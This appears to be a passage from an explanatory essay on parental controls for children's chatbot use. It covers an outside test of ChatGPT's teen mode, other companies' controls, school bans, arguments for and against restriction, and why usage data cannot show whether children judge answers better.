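The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is the most detailed outside test of the teen version. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the launch. Some protections held, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but teenagers could easily skip study mode's tutoring and leave the study hours a parent had set. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after testers told the chatbot they were 13.

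The alerts were the most worrying failure. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent got an alert. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). Parents got alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

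That may be right, but a setup delay could also explain a few of the missing alerts if the testers began straight away. According to the help page, notifications can take a few hours to start working after two accounts are linked. A family whose crisis came during those hours might also get no alert. The institute takes some of its money from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, and says they have no influence on its results.

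The institute fears that the teen version could give parents false confidence, so their trust may need calibrating too. If two in every 100 teenagers have conversations their parents urgently need to know about, and alerts catch half of these cases, 99 parents hear nothing and one of them still has a child in trouble. For a parent who gets no alert, the risk has fallen from 2% to about 1%, which is much less reassuring than most parents would assume.

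Making the alerts more sensitive would cause more false alarms. In a July 2026 update to *Apresentamos o controle dos pais*, the Portuguese version of its launch post for parental controls, OpenAI describes the newer alerts as deliberately narrow, so that fiction, gaming and general anger shouldn't trigger them.

### Other companies and schools

Other companies' controls have mostly let parents decide whether, when and where a child can use AI. Driscoll and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Google's Family Link let parents turn Gemini on or off, with a minimum age of 13 and parental consent. Apple's Screen Time could block Apple's own AI features and their link to ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Family Safety could block Copilot. Amazon let parents set content and time limits on the children's version of Alexa+.

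Age limits are older and weaker than most of these controls. When Yu and colleagues did their interviews in 2024, ChatGPT and Meta AI both required users to be at least 13 but relied on them to give their real age. Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, then had no age controls that parents could use. One of the teenagers suggested that parents restrict Character.AI and similar apps but leave ChatGPT alone, because people mainly use it for information. That rule is at least based on what each product is for, but it overlooks the many teenagers who confide in ChatGPT.

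In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced much broader restrictions. Education Week reported that New York City's ban on student use of generative AI covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. It is too early to tell how either policy has affected students' judgement.

A school ban doesn't control what happens at home. In one family that Zhang and colleagues studied, two teenage brothers used ChatGPT on the family computer because their school restricted generative AI. This may have been an improvement, since their parents were more likely to see what they were doing. In another family, a boy admitted during the interview that he had created an account at school to look up maths problems, although he wasn't allowed to.

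A class can also learn to judge AI under a ban on student use by marking screenshots or printed answers, if the district's rules allow it. But the students couldn't ask follow-up questions, which is the habit the French workshop most clearly improved.

### The case for restriction

Restriction makes most sense where a mistake is too harmful for a child to learn from by trial and error, such as taking the wrong dose of a painkiller or, for a lonely 12-year-old, trusting a chatbot that encourages keeping secrets. A child who copies a wrong date, by contrast, loses a mark and may be more careful next time.

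Waiting may also make a child better at judging answers, even if she never uses a chatbot in the meantime. After five more years of ordinary lessons, she will catch mistakes at 15 that she would have missed at 10.

A child who is banned from using a chatbot may not lose much useful practice. Using an assistant improves her judgement only if she finds out which answers were wrong, and a child who copies answers alone seldom does. Two years of copying could leave her in the habit of accepting every answer. If the alternative is unsupervised copying, a ban could easily be better for her calibration as well as her maths.

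But delaying access helps only if adults use the time to prepare the child. If parents ban chatbots until 14 and then hand over the phone without any explanation, their daughter starts with more knowledge of the world but no experience of how an assistant goes wrong.

### The case against it

A child loses much more from a ban if adults would otherwise have checked answers with her, because she misses that practice. Driscoll and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing bans could leave children with fewer chances to develop AI literacy. They also cite research suggesting that too much restriction can hinder children's ability to regulate themselves. Their own interviews didn't measure either effect. The European survey that linked restriction to fewer risks also linked it to fewer online skills, which is consistent with their argument, though restriction may not be the cause.

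Restriction can also keep parents from seeing what a child is doing. In the posts Berkane and colleagues studied, one parent knew that her daughter was deleting her chats, and Yu and colleagues note that children can alter the history that parents rely on. Teenagers can also leave OpenAI's parental controls by unlinking their accounts. Families will find it harder to discuss what a teenager does out of sight, as with banned television programmes.

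A lot may depend on how the parent reacts, as with the boy who had the secret school account. His parent laughed, touched his face and praised his honesty, so the two can still talk about what he looked up and whether it was correct. If his parent had taken away his laptop, the boy probably wouldn't tell them about another account.

The effects of restriction are hard to judge from families like these. In the Reddit posts, parents typically deleted an app after finding something alarming, so the children with restrictions may already have been in more trouble than those without.

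Some rules limit the risk while still letting children practise using a chatbot. In one family studied by Zhang and colleagues, the children had to bring each question to a parent before typing it in, so that the parents could check for cheating and unsuitable topics. Parents could also use that moment to ask the child how likely the chatbot is to get the question right, and then look up the answer together. That would be exhausting with a teenager who asks 30 questions a day, but it could work with an eight-year-old who asks three.

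### Why access data can't settle it

Controls produce plenty of data on hours of use, blocked requests and alerts. But a student can use a chatbot less without getting better at judging its answers, so companies and schools may mistake a fall in use for success. In an invented example, a student normally asks 200 questions a month, and the assistant answers 95% of them correctly.

| | Questions asked | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d') |
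|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 152 of 190 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 0.59 |
| Time limit | 100 | 76 of 95 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.59 |
| No limit, after practice | 200 | 171 of 190 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1.81 |

The time limit and the practice both halve the number of wrong answers she accepts. The time limit also makes her miss 76 right answers she would have used, and she is still as likely to believe a wrong answer when she gets one. Practice makes her much better at judging answers, but a record of her use would show no change.

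With full transcripts of a girl's chats, a parent who knows the subject could find the chatbot's wrong answers, but the transcripts wouldn't show whether she believed them, checked them in a textbook or handed them in. If she stops asking about history, she may have learned that the chatbot is weak on it, finished the history project or moved to another app.

To find out whether a restriction improves judgement, researchers would have to compare how well young people judge the same mix of right and wrong answers with and without the restriction. OpenAI moved teenagers' accounts to the teen version gradually, which could have allowed a fair comparison between those already moved and those not yet moved, if the order didn't depend on anything about the teenagers. The next control will offer the same opportunity, but researchers would need to test the teenagers' judgement as well as the chatbot.
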